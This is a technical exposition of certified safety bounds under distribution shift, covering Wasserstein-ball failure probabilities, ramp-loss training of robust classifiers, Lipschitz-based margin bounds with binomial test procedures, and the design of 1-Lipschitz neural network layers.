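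Squaring the score before applying the bound removes most of the background. The mean of the squared scores is about 0.0001 and the threshold becomes 0.81, so the bound without shift falls to about 0.00012. But squaring a score that lies between 0 and 1 can double its Lipschitz constant. If the constant rises from 1 to 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound under shift is 0.022 for the raw score and 0.025 for the squared one. The background accounts for half of the first bound and almost none of the second, and the rest comes from the Lipschitz term. Replacing the score with a ramp that is zero below some near-miss threshold also reduces the background at the expense of a steeper slope. This ramp is built from the score instead of the distance to failure.

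### Training a linear classifier on the ramp loss

A developer can also choose the classifier to make the worst-case failure probability small. For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that this is the same as minimizing a regularized ramp loss:

ε × ‖w‖ + average of R(y(w·x + b))

Here R(u) is 1 for u ≤ 0, 1 − u for u between 0 and 1, and 0 for u ≥ 1. The norm ‖w‖ matches the metric on inputs, and labels cannot change as mass moves.

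The proof is a change of variables. The distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, so the dual formula contains the term 1 − λy(w·x + b)/‖w‖. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so Ho-Nguyen and Wright set ‖w‖ equal to λ, which removes the multiplier from the formula. After training, ‖w‖ is the steepness of the ramp, so a classifier with ‖w‖ = 2 corresponds to a ramp of width 0.5.

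The robust version of the hinge loss has the same penalty ε‖w‖. Because the hinge is never below the ramp, a robust support vector machine's objective value is an upper bound on its worst-case misclassification probability over the W1 ball around the training data. The bound may be loose if some training points lie far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright consider a finite training set that may not be perfectly separable by any classifier in the class. If the Wasserstein radius ε is small enough, the robust solution makes as few training errors as possible and, among the classifiers that do so, has the largest margin γ*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. Its worst-case failure probability is the minimum training error rate plus ε/γ*. With n equally weighted points, the radius is small enough when ε < γ*/n, so a thousand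 points and a margin of 0.1 require a radius below 0.0001. Ordinary adversarial training, which protects each point against moves up to a fixed size, can instead stop at any classifier whose margin exceeds that size.

#### The cost of losing convexity

The ramp is not convex, so a descent method may settle in a local minimum. An integer program can find the global minimum but scales badly with the size of the training set. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smooth the corners of the ramp, replace ‖w‖ with a multiple of its square, and use a standard gradient method. With their smoothing parameter of 0.05, the smoothed ramp is about 0.965 at the boundary, slightly below the indicator. This makes little difference to training, but a certificate for the trained classifier should use the exact ramp.

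The first experiments looked for local minima on synthetic data. The inputs came from two normal distributions and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and each was labelled by the sign of its first coordinate. For each problem size, the method ran from twenty random starting points on each of ten datasets. In 5 dimensions, all runs on a dataset reached the same solution once it had 800 to 1,600 points, depending on the distribution. In 40 dimensions, this took 6,400 to 12,800 points. Agreement across twenty runs is good evidence of a single minimum, but the test covers only data that a linear boundary separates perfectly.

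The second experiment compared the ramp with the hinge on corrupted training data. Ho-Nguyen and Wright selected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of 10,000 training points in 10 dimensions. For each selected point with a positive first coordinate, they reversed the label and moved the point further from the true boundary, which altered about 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the data. They then measured errors on 100,000 clean test points and repeated the procedure on 20 datasets for each distribution. The test error of the hinge classifier rose sharply with the share of altered points, while that of the ramp classifier was much more stable. This is because a point far on the wrong side has a large hinge loss and pulls the boundary towards it, whereas its ramp loss is 1 however far away it is (see the table above).

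They also plotted the mean distance to the boundary among the fraction α of clean test points closest to it, for a range of α. The ramp curve was always on or above the hinge curve. A larger mean at every α implies a smaller worst-case failure probability under Wasserstein shift at every radius. However, both losses used the same fixed penalty of 0.1, and tuning the hinge classifier's penalty to the corrupted data might have narrowed the gap.

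#### When there is only one stationary point

A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which descent cannot get stuck. The theorem assumes that the density of the inputs is the same in every direction from the origin, that the correct label is the sign of w*·x for some unit vector w*, that the classifier has no offset b, and that the penalty is ½ε‖w‖². Then the only stationary point (a weight vector at which the gradient is zero) is a positive multiple of w*, and it is the global minimum.

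The argument begins with the gradient. Only inputs with a score between 0 and 1 on the correct side lie on the slope of the ramp, so a stationary point must satisfy

εw = E[yx, counted only where 0 ≤ y(w·x) ≤ 1]

The right-hand side therefore has to point along w. If w is not aligned with w*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright split the counted region into a part that is symmetric about w and a remainder that lies entirely to one side. The symmetric part contributes a vector along w, but the remainder does not, so the equation fails. If w = αw*, the equation reduces to one about the length α:

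εα = E[|w*·x|, counted only where |w*·x| ≤ 1/α]

The left side rises from zero as α increases and the right side never rises, so they meet exactly once. This argument does not cover w = 0, but the objective decreases from there in the direction of w*, so zero is not a minimum.

These conditions are strong, since real data are rarely symmetric and the theorem concerns the full distribution, not a sample. Ho-Nguyen and Wright informally extend the idea to labels that flip at random with probability below one half. The objective is then a mixture of the clean problem and its mirror image, with more weight on the clean one. Their corruption experiment flips labels on one side only and moves the points outward, so this argument only partly explains the results.

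### Classifiers without a parametric form

The ramp formula does not require a linear classifier. In *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, Chen and Xie (2025) minimize the worst-case misclassification probability over a W1 ball around n training samples, allowing the classifier to be any measurable function from inputs to labels. Without the ball, a function that memorizes the samples and assigns arbitrary labels elsewhere would be optimal, because it has no training error.

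Their metric has a finite label-change cost κ, so a correctly classified sample can become an error either by moving to a region where the classifier gives another answer or by changing its label in place. Its distance to failure is the smaller of κ and the distance to that region. In the running example, κ = 0.4 leaves the closest inputs at distance 0.1 and puts all the others at 0.4, which raises the worst case from 0.028 to 0.0325. If ε is at least κ, the worst case is 1 for every classifier, because the adversary can change every label. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had already written the worst-case risk of a fixed linear classifier under this metric as a small linear program, and minimizing over its auxiliary variables gives the same ramp, with distance capped at κ.

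Searching over all functions is impossible, so Chen and Xie restrict the ball to distributions on the observed input locations. The classifier then only needs to choose a label for each training point, and it gives any new input the label of the nearest training point. The best labels sometimes differ from the recorded ones. An isolated point with an odd label makes it easy to move all its neighbours into error, so relabelling it can lower the worst-case error even though it adds one certain training error. If ε is at most 1/n times the smallest distance between two training points, no relabelling helps and the method reduces to an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier.

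The resulting integer program has one yes-or-no variable for each pair of training point and label, and is practical for a few hundred points. For larger sets, Chen and Xie allow fractional values and give each point the label with the largest value. They prove that the resulting worst case is at most twice the optimal one. On synthetic sets of 200 points, the average excess over the best known lower bound ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 per cent, and the top of that range is slightly above the 10 per cent stated in the paper's text. In the slowest setting, the approximation took 0.35 seconds and the exact method took 59 seconds.

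The accuracy results are mixed. On a synthetic dataset with a wavy boundary, the method classified 79.4 per cent of test points correctly, against 72.3 for nearest neighbours and 67.3 for logistic regression. Chen and Xie also applied it to features from a trained neural network on nine small image-classification tasks. It was the most accurate method on six, but its lead never exceeded 0.26 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. All of these tests used data from the training distribution, so they measure protection against overfitting, not drift.

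The restricted problem also underestimates the worst case, because the restricted ball leaves out every distribution that puts mass between the training points. Chen and Xie prove that the gap vanishes as the sample grows, but the sample sizes their guarantees require are enormous. For normally distributed classes, the requirement contains the factor η^(−2d−2), where η is the tolerated error and d is the number of dimensions. For η = 0.1 and d = 10, that factor alone is 10²². The paper's subtitle, *Bypassing the Curse of Dimensionality*, is accurate for the size of the optimization problem but not for these guarantees.

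A direct argument avoids the gap. If a new input takes its label from a training point other than x, it is at least as close to that point as to x, so by the triangle inequality its distance from x is at least half that point's distance from x. The true distance to failure is therefore at least half the distance that the restricted problem uses. Halving every distance has the same effect as doubling the radius, so the restricted worst case at radius 2ε is an upper bound on the true worst case at radius ε, for any sample size and dimension.

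## Margins in a score with a known Lipschitz constant

The exact formula and the ramp loss both use the distance to failure d(x, A), which testers rarely know. A proven lower bound on that distance is enough for a guarantee, and testers can often get one from a continuous score. For the brake, the score could be the gap between the stopped robot and the pedestrian crossing. For a classifier, it could be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

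Let h be a score that is zero or negative exactly on the failure set A, and let L be its Lipschitz constant or any proven upper bound on it. Then

d(x, A) ≥ max(0, h(x))/L

Any failing input a has h(a) ≤ 0, so h(x) ≤ h(x) − h(a) ≤ L·d(x, a). Every failing input is therefore at least h(x)/L away from x. We call max(0, h(x))/L the certified distance.

Suppose the brake's overshoot rises by 1 metre over the first millimetre of water and by 3 metres over the second. Its score is 3 metres minus the overshoot, and L is 3 metres per millimetre. At a depth of 1 mm the score is 2, so the certified distance is 2/3 mm, which is also the true distance. At 0 mm the score is 3 and the certified distance is 1 mm, but the robot doesn't reach the crossing until the water is 1.67 mm deep. The certified distance is shorter than the true distance there because the overshoot rises slowly over the first millimetre.

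For a classifier, Brau and colleagues get a certified distance by dividing the gap between the top two class scores by √2 × L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the full vector of class scores under Euclidean distance. The √2 is needed because one score can fall while the other rises. A test on labelled data should instead use the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and give a wrong answer a certified distance of zero.

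The certified distance is exact for linear scores. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, networks designed to have the same property by keeping the length of the score's gradient at exactly 1.

### The two-term margin bound

Choose a margin width m > 0 and count every input with a score below m as a near miss. For every Q in the W1 ball of radius ε,

Q(A) ≤ P(h(x) < m) + Lε/m

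This adapts the earlier bound Q(A) ≤ P(d(x, A) < δ) + ε/δ by taking δ = m/L. Under the optimal coupling of P and Q, mass that ends in A either started as a near miss or lost at least m of its score, which requires moving at least m/L. By Markov's inequality, the share of mass that moves that far is at most the average distance moved divided by m/L, and therefore at most Lε/m.

The near-miss term, P(h(x) < m), is a property of the test distribution, so testers can estimate it by counting scores below m. Some statements of the bound also count scores of exactly m, which can only increase this term. The crossing term, Lε/m, bounds the probability mass that starts outside the margin and crosses all of it.

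The method is old. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, apply Markov's inequality to a coupling to show that the square of the Prokhorov metric is at most W1. The Prokhorov metric is the smallest δ such that Q(B) ≤ P(within δ of B) + δ for every set B. For a score with L = 1, their result is the two-term bound with m = √ε.

#### The ramp version

The two-term bound charges the full amount for every near miss, even one that is almost at the edge of the margin. Applying a ramp to the score instead gives

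Q(A) ≤ E_P[ramp_m(x)] + Lε/m, where ramp_m(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, h(x))/m)

This ramp equals 1 on every failure and has Lipschitz constant at most L/m, so it is a sound surrogate for the failure indicator. It never exceeds the near-miss indicator, so its bound is never worse than the two-term bound of the same width.

In the running example, 1 per cent of the inputs lie at distance 0.1 from failure, 9 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 2, and ε is 0.01. Suppose first that the score is the exact distance to failure, with L = 1.

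| Margin width m | Near-miss term | Crossing term | Two-term bound | Ramp version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

At the best width, the two-term bound is 0.03 and the ramp version reaches the exact worst case, 0.028.

The best two-term bound is at most twice the best ramp bound. At the ramp's best width, the two bounds differ by at most the share of near misses. An adversary who could make each point fail by moving it by its certified distance would move all those near misses into failure, so the ramp bound is at least as large as their share. If the certified distances have constant density near zero, the ratio is √2. For example, with a density of 1 and ε = 0.01, the two-term bound is 0.2 and the ramp bound is 0.141.

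### Choosing the margin width

The margin width involves the same trade-off as the width of the ramp loss, and the crossing term Lε/m also sets a minimum. If the tolerated failure probability is α, this term must be below α, so the certified distance m/L must exceed ε/α. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the distance must exceed 0.2. The running example passes with a width of 0.5, but a width of 0.1 could not pass whatever the test results.

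If few inputs lie between two candidate widths, the wider one is better, because it lowers the crossing term and adds few inputs to the margin. The best width is therefore often just below a cluster of scores, as at 0.5 in the table.

### Shifts that limit individual moves

The crossing term exists because a W1 radius limits only the average distance moved. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest distance that any mass has to travel under the best coupling. If this is at most β, no input outside the margin can reach failure once m exceeds Lβ, and the bound becomes

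Q(A) ≤ P(h(x) ≤ Lβ)

This is simpler and usually much smaller, but it excludes the rare long move that a W1 ball includes, such as a flood in one trip out of two hundred.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow both kinds of move and give each its own limit. Their ball contains every distribution that results from moving all the inputs by at most δ and then replacing a share ρ of the mass with anything at all. They give variations in image texture or sensor readings as examples of the local part, and changes in a population's make-up as an example of the global part. The failure probability in this ball is at most

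P(h(x) ≤ Lδ) + ρ

For every δ, a W1 ball of radius ε lies inside such a ball with ρ = ε/δ, and replacing the W1 ball with this larger one gives the two-term bound.

If the testers know something about the drift, stating δ and ρ directly can give a much tighter bound. Suppose that in the running example 1 per cent of the inputs come from new users, 20 units away, and all other inputs move by at most 0.04. The W1 distance can then be about 0.24, and the worst-case failure rate over a W1 ball of that radius is about 0.20. With δ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01, because no test input is within 0.04 of failure. The W1 radius is large because the new users are far away, even though they are only 1 per cent of the inputs.

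### A loose constant acts like a larger radius

Both bounds depend on the shift only through the product Lε, because the distribution of scores moves by at most Lε, as in the conformal analysis by Xu and colleagues. The best ramp bound is the largest probability of a score at or below zero under any distribution of scores within Lε of the old one.

Testers who can prove only a constant k times the true one therefore get the same bound as they would with the true constant and a radius of kε. For example, if the score is the exact distance, its true constant is 1. Testers who can prove only that L ≤ 2 certify half of each distance, and the ramp version gives 0.048, the earlier result for halved distances. This is also the exact worst case at ε = 0.02.

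| Proven constant / true constant | Effective radius | Ramp bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 |

The bound grows more slowly than k because the adversary has to use inputs increasingly far from failure. If mass lies evenly up to the edge of the failure set, the bound grows like √k, but a constant that is loose by a factor of 200 still makes this guarantee vacuous. Looseness of that size is a concern for neural networks, because Brau and colleagues warn that the easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is typically far too large.

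A loose certified distance affects the bound only for inputs that the adversary would move. For the brake with ε = 0.05 mm, the certified distance at 0 mm is 40 per cent too small, yet the bound is exact because the adversary uses the whole budget on trips in 1 mm of water, where the certified distance is correct. The failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.275.

#### Rescaling the score

Multiplying the score by ten multiplies every margin and L by ten, so the certified distances don't change. Large margins therefore don't show how robust a model is unless the Lipschitz constant is also reported. Brau and colleagues make the same point about ordinary networks. An ordinary network may have a much larger margin at an input than a Lipschitz-bounded network, yet that margin may shrink to zero over a far shorter distance.

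Scaling scores by different amounts can weaken the guarantee. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which plans safe motion under distribution shift, divides each prediction error by a scale σ that varies between predictions. A W1 error of ε in the data then becomes an error of up to ε/σ_min in the scores, where σ_min is the smallest scale, so one very small scale weakens the guarantee for all the predictions.

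A nonlinear transformation of the score, however, can increase the certified distance. In one of their simulations, Cherenson and colleagues score a vehicle's position by its squared distance from the centre of an obstacle minus the square of the obstacle's radius. Suppose the radius is 1 and the vehicle is 5 units from the centre, so the score is 24 and the true distance to a collision is 4. The slope of the squared distance grows with distance, so if the vehicle can be up to 20 units from the centre, L is 40 and the certified distance is only 24/40 = 0.6. Taking the square root before subtracting the radius gives a score that is negative for exactly the same collisions. This score is 4 with L = 1, so it certifies the full distance.

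### Slope bounds that hold only nearby

A global constant has to cover the steepest part of the score anywhere, even if no test input is near it. Suppose instead that the testers can prove a bound L_local on the rate at which the score changes between x and any input within distance R of x. Then

d(x, A) ≥ min(R, h(x)/L_local)

The proof has two cases. If the nearest failure is more than R away, the distance is at least R. If it is closer, the local bound applies there, and the distance is at least h(x)/L_local.

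For example, let h(x) = 0.3 and let the global constant be 10, which certifies a distance of 0.03. If the local constant within 0.2 of x is 1, the certified distance rises to 0.2. If the local constant within 0.25 of x is 1.2, enlarging R to 0.25 raises the certified distance to 0.25, where R and h(x)/L_local are equal. A larger R can't raise it further, because L_local never falls as R grows.

The certified distance now uses a different constant at each input, so a single margin in the score no longer makes sense. Testers can put the certified distances c(x) directly into the bound, as P(c(x) < δ) + ε/δ or its ramp version. The function c only has to be a valid lower bound on the distance at the inputs drawn from P, and it need not be Lipschitz.

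It is also enough for the slope bound to hold near the failure set. Cherenson and colleagues need a constant only for inputs within β of failure, since no input farther away can reach failure within their ball. Under W1, a constant that holds within distance R of A gives the same formula with the minimum. To use a local constant, however, testers have to know roughly where the failures are.

*TRACE* (2026) treats the global Lipschitz constant as computationally intractable and replaces it with a high quantile of the gradient lengths on held-out examples. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to bound the sampling error of that quantile. This ensures that few inputs from the same distribution have a steeper gradient, but it doesn't bound the slope between those inputs and the nearest failure. As in the earlier example with a flat stretch, every measured gradient can be zero while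 the score changes steeply a short distance away. The method is reasonable for diagnosing why a model's risk has changed, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on the slope.

### A test procedure

Suppose the testers have a score with a proven constant L. Before looking at any results, they fix the margin width m and a confidence level, say 95 per cent. They then draw N independent inputs from P and count the number k with a score below m. They compute a binomial upper confidence bound q̄ on the near-miss term, which is the largest probability q at which k or fewer near misses would still occur at least 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee is that, with 95 per cent confidence,

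Q(A) ≤ q̄ + Lε/m for every Q in the W1 ball

With no near misses in 10,000 samples, q̄ solves (1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05, so it is about 0.0003, as before. If m/L is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the crossing term is 0.02, and sampling error hardly matters. With 100 near misses, as we would expect in the running example, q̄ is 0.0118 and the guarantee is about 0.032. It would be 0.03 if the testers knew P exactly.

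The confidence statement concerns only P, so a single test gives a guarantee for every radius at once. The testers can therefore calculate how much drift the system can tolerate. In the case without near misses, the failure probability stays below 2 per cent as long as the W1 distance is below (0.02 − 0.0003) × 0.5, or about 0.0099. A regulator who disagrees with the testers' choice of ε can calculate the bound for another value from the same test.

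#### Choosing the width after seeing the data

Testers will want to try several widths m and report the smallest bound. If each bound has 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong may be well over 5 per cent, and the smallest is more likely than the others to be wrong. They can avoid this by choosing m on one batch of samples and testing on a fresh batch.

They can also require more confidence for each width. Allowing each of ten widths an error probability of 0.5 per cent keeps the overall error probability within 5 per cent. With no near misses in 10,000 samples, this raises q̄ only from 0.0003 to 0.00053. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all widths at once, but with the same sample it adds about 0.012 to the near-miss term, forty times the 0.0003. A short list of widths is therefore usually better when near misses are rare.

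Cherenson and colleagues have a similar problem with a safety filter that lets a fast controller drive a vehicle for as long as possible before a cautious backup takes over. At each moment, the filter simulates N noisy runs for each of several hand-over times. It counts the runs with a score of at most Lβ, and accepts a hand-over time if the upper confidence bound on the probability of such a score is below the tolerance. Because the simulations for different times are independent, the paper uses the Šidák correction, which gives each of M candidates an error probability of 1 − (1 − e)^(1/M), where e is the overall error. With ten candidates and e = 0.1, each gets about 0.0105.

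In one simulation, they set the true noise to lie within β of the sampled noise and checked the chosen hand-over time in 100 trials for each setting. It met the safety requirement in 94 to 100 per cent of trials, and the guarantee was 90 per cent. In a racing-car simulation with noise that differed from the model's, the filter raised the share of half laps completed safely from 76 to 92 per cent of 50 runs. However, they estimated the car's constant as 2.0 from 100 recorded laps, so the formal guarantee for the car depends on that estimate being large enough in situations the laps may not have included. The paper allows for constants estimated with a confidence level, but testers would then have to add the probability that the estimate is wrong to the sampling error.

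#### Confidence about this sample or about samples on average

Conformal prediction solves the reverse problem of finding the threshold for a target probability. Suppose the target is 90 per cent, and a shift can change every score by up to 0.05 and replace 2 per cent of them with arbitrary values. Ignoring sampling error, the threshold is the 92nd percentile of the old scores plus 0.05.

The guarantee of Aolaritei and colleagues holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample may get a threshold that is too low and never find out. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens it to hold with high probability over the calibration sample. The binomial test above already gives this stronger kind of guarantee, which suits a safety case because a developer deploys one system based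 on one test.

### When the score misses a real failure

The margin bound applies to the set where the score h is zero or negative, which may not be the set of real failures. The two sets match closely for the car, because its score is its distance to the edge of the track and the engineers want to keep it from leaving the track. But for a language model, h would often be a learned monitor, a second model that rates how safe each answer is. The bound then doesn't cover real harms that the monitor rates as safe, and a bound on an average harm score has the same gap.

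Classifiers have a version of the same problem. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified region. Labelled tests catch errors at the test inputs but miss the case where an image of a 3 gradually changes into an 8 and the model still outputs 3, because the score keeps 3 as the correct label.

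Developers have several ways to respond, and all of them cost something.

A buffer can extend the guarantee to every real failure if the developer can show that all of them score at most b, for some positive b. The developer then replaces h with h − b, which also makes more inputs count as near misses. In the running example with exact distances, a buffer of 0.1 raises the worst-case bound from 0.028 to 0.035, and a buffer of 0.4 raises it to 0.101. The larger buffer puts the inputs at distance 0.5 within 0.1 of the new failure threshold. Like the floor on a harm score, b has to hold for undiscovered harms too, and a monitor that gives its highest rating to some harmful answer has no useful b.

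The minimum of several scores with Lipschitz constant L also has constant L, so the bound applies directly to a system that fails whenever any of its monitors reports a failure. Cherenson and colleagues build their score as a minimum over obstacles and moments in time. However, the near misses of all the monitors add up, and monitors trained on similar data may miss the same harms.

People can label a random sample of the system's behaviour and count the harms that the monitor rated as safe. If they find none in 10,000 cases, the rate of missed harms under P is at most 0.0003 with 95 per cent confidence. To extend this bound to Q, let r(x) be the probability that input x leads to a missed harm, and suppose that r has Lipschitz constant L_r. The rate under Q is then at most L_r·ε higher than under P. For L_r = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.0053. But L_r has the same drawbacks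 as L_η, the constant for label probabilities. It cannot be computed from the monitor's weights, and it is infinite if r jumps at some boundary between inputs.

The developer can state a weaker guarantee, which limits only how often the monitor's score will fall to zero. This is still useful if the monitor blocks every such answer, because it limits how many answers will be blocked after the inputs drift, to at most 3 per cent in the running example. Any harm that reaches users in such a system comes from an answer the monitor missed, so the guarantee covers the system's usefulness and not its safety.

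## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

The margin bound needs a proven Lipschitz constant L for the score, but the constants people can prove for ordinary trained networks are usually very large. Researchers have therefore designed networks whose constant is at most 1 by construction.

### Estimating L for a trained network

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add an offset, with activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Under straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the trivial bound.

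The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can grow exponentially with depth. If each of thirty layers can double a vector's length, the product L is about a billion, so a margin of 10 gives a certified distance below 10⁻⁸.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound because it is computed as if each layer stretched a vector most in the direction that the next layer also stretches most. Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. After a ReLU, the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, respectively. Both spectral norms are 10, so their product is 100. But the whole network leaves positive coordinates unchanged and sets negative ones to 0, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

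Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and the known exact methods, such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search, take exponential time. The main compromise is LipSDP, a semidefinite program, which is an optimization problem whose constraint says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It uses a property of ReLU that the product ignores. Take two inputs to the network, and suppose that a neuron's value before the ReLU differs by u between them. Its value after the ReLU then differs by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest γ such that

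(change in output)² + sum over neurons of λv(u − v) ≤ γ × (change in input)²

holds for every input change and every set of values v, including sets that no real pair of inputs produces. Because the sum is never negative for real pairs, the output changes by at most √γ times the change in input, so L = √γ is valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps to one multiplier per neuron, which avoids known counterexamples to a version that also couples different neurons.

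LipSDP becomes too slow for deep and wide networks because its matrix has rows for every neuron. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the optimization by setting the multipliers with a formula, one layer at a time, and gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) reports that in published tests, ECLipsE-Fast consistently gives a much smaller bound than the product and a larger one than the semidefinite programs. The paper also derives new formulas, some of which give each neuron its own multiplier, and combines them to improve on ECLipsE-Fast. The methods give these bounds for the two-layer example.

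| Method | Bound on L |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 100 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.7 |
| Syed and Hu's formula based on row sums | 1 |
| LipSDP | 1 |

The row-sum formula is exact here because each neuron depends on only one coordinate. Syed and Hu warn that it is hard to predict which formula will be best for a given network.

Knowing an ordinary network's exact Lipschitz constant would not move its decision boundary further from the data. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, around one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The correct class leads by 10.2 at the image, but the lead vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid method can certify more than that. In a network built to be 1-Lipschitz, the correct class leads by only about 0.34 at the image, but the certified distance is 0.24.

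### Layers with a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the two-layer example, the first layer then multiplies the coordinates by 1 and 0.01, and the second by 0.01 and 1. The proven bound is 1, but the network shrinks both coordinates a hundredfold, so its true constant is 0.01 and its margins are tiny. The gradients used in training shrink in the same way.

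Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. ReLU still shortens a vector whenever it sets a negative entry to zero, so designers often replace it. One replacement, MaxMin, outputs the larger of two numbers followed by the smaller, which only reorders them.

#### Penalties towards orthogonal weights

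A developer can add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, where I is the identity matrix and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a suitable step size, is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step changes a singular value s, the factor by which W stretches one of its principal directions, to s(3 − s²)/2. Four steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

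Each training update moves W away from orthogonality, and developers have time for only a few correction steps after each one. The weights end up close to orthogonal but don't meet a strict limit on the spectral norm. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the proven bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 1.37 instead of 1, so the developer still has to bound the norms after training.

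#### Parameterizations

A parameterization makes the constraint hold whatever the optimizer does. The optimizer changes a free matrix θ, and the layer uses a matrix W calculated from θ. The Cayley transform does this in two steps:

1. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A.
2. Compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The inverse always exists, because xᵀAx = 0 for every x, so (I + A)x can be zero only if x is.

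Transposing swaps I − A and I + A, so

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I

The last step works because I + A and I − A commute. If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees.

In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, the full weight matrix is too large to invert. A Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley formula can be applied to each one. The layer then has to Fourier-transform every input and transform the result back, even after training.

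The almost-orthogonal layer, AOL, needs no inverse. It computes θᵀθ, adds up the absolute values in each row i to get a number Dᵢ, and divides column i of θ by √Dᵢ. The proof that the result has a norm of at most 1 uses the inequality xᵢxⱼ ≤ (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2, with absolute values where signs differ. It gives

‖θx‖² ≤ sum over i of Dᵢxᵢ²

and replacing each xᵢ by xᵢ/√Dᵢ turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖². For example, let θ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The row sums of θᵀθ are 2 and 3, and the resulting W stretches its two principal directions by factors of 1 and 0.41. W has orthogonal columns only if θ does. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, cite evidence that such layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

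Other parameterizations depend on numerical approximations. SOC uses the matrix exponential of A, which is orthogonal, but computes only finitely many terms of the infinite series that defines it. LOT computes an inverse matrix square root with Newton's method. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that both approximations can break the 1-Lipschitz constraint. In their experiments, LOT lost orthogonality on badly conditioned parameters even in 64-bit arithmetic.

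Their own layer, BRO, uses W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses the part of the input that lies in the column space of V and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal. A single BRO layer can produce only reflections of this kind, but networks with many of them perform about as well as those with the more flexible layers.

#### Residual layers

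Many networks add each layer's output to its input, giving x + g(x). If g has constant 1, this sum can have constant 2, so the product bound doubles with every layer. The convex potential layer, CPL, instead computes

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The subtracted term is a gradient step on a convex function. Such steps never move two points further apart if they are short enough, and 2/‖W‖² is the longest step for which this always holds. For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A related layer, SLL, replaces ‖W‖² with row sums like those in AOL.

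Brau and colleagues cite a theorem that residual 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers need.

#### Optimization on the orthogonal manifold

An ordinary gradient step moves W off the orthogonal manifold, the set of orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues instead turn the gradient into a skew-symmetric matrix Δ and multiply W by the rotation exp(Δ), which keeps W orthogonal.

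The exact exponential is slow to compute, so LipNeXt uses only the first few terms of the series when Δ is small. For the smallest updates it stops at the second-order term. The resulting error can stretch a direction by about two parts in ten million per update, or about 0.2 per cent over ten thousand updates. LipNeXt therefore replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius fell from 73.2 to 72.3 per cent.

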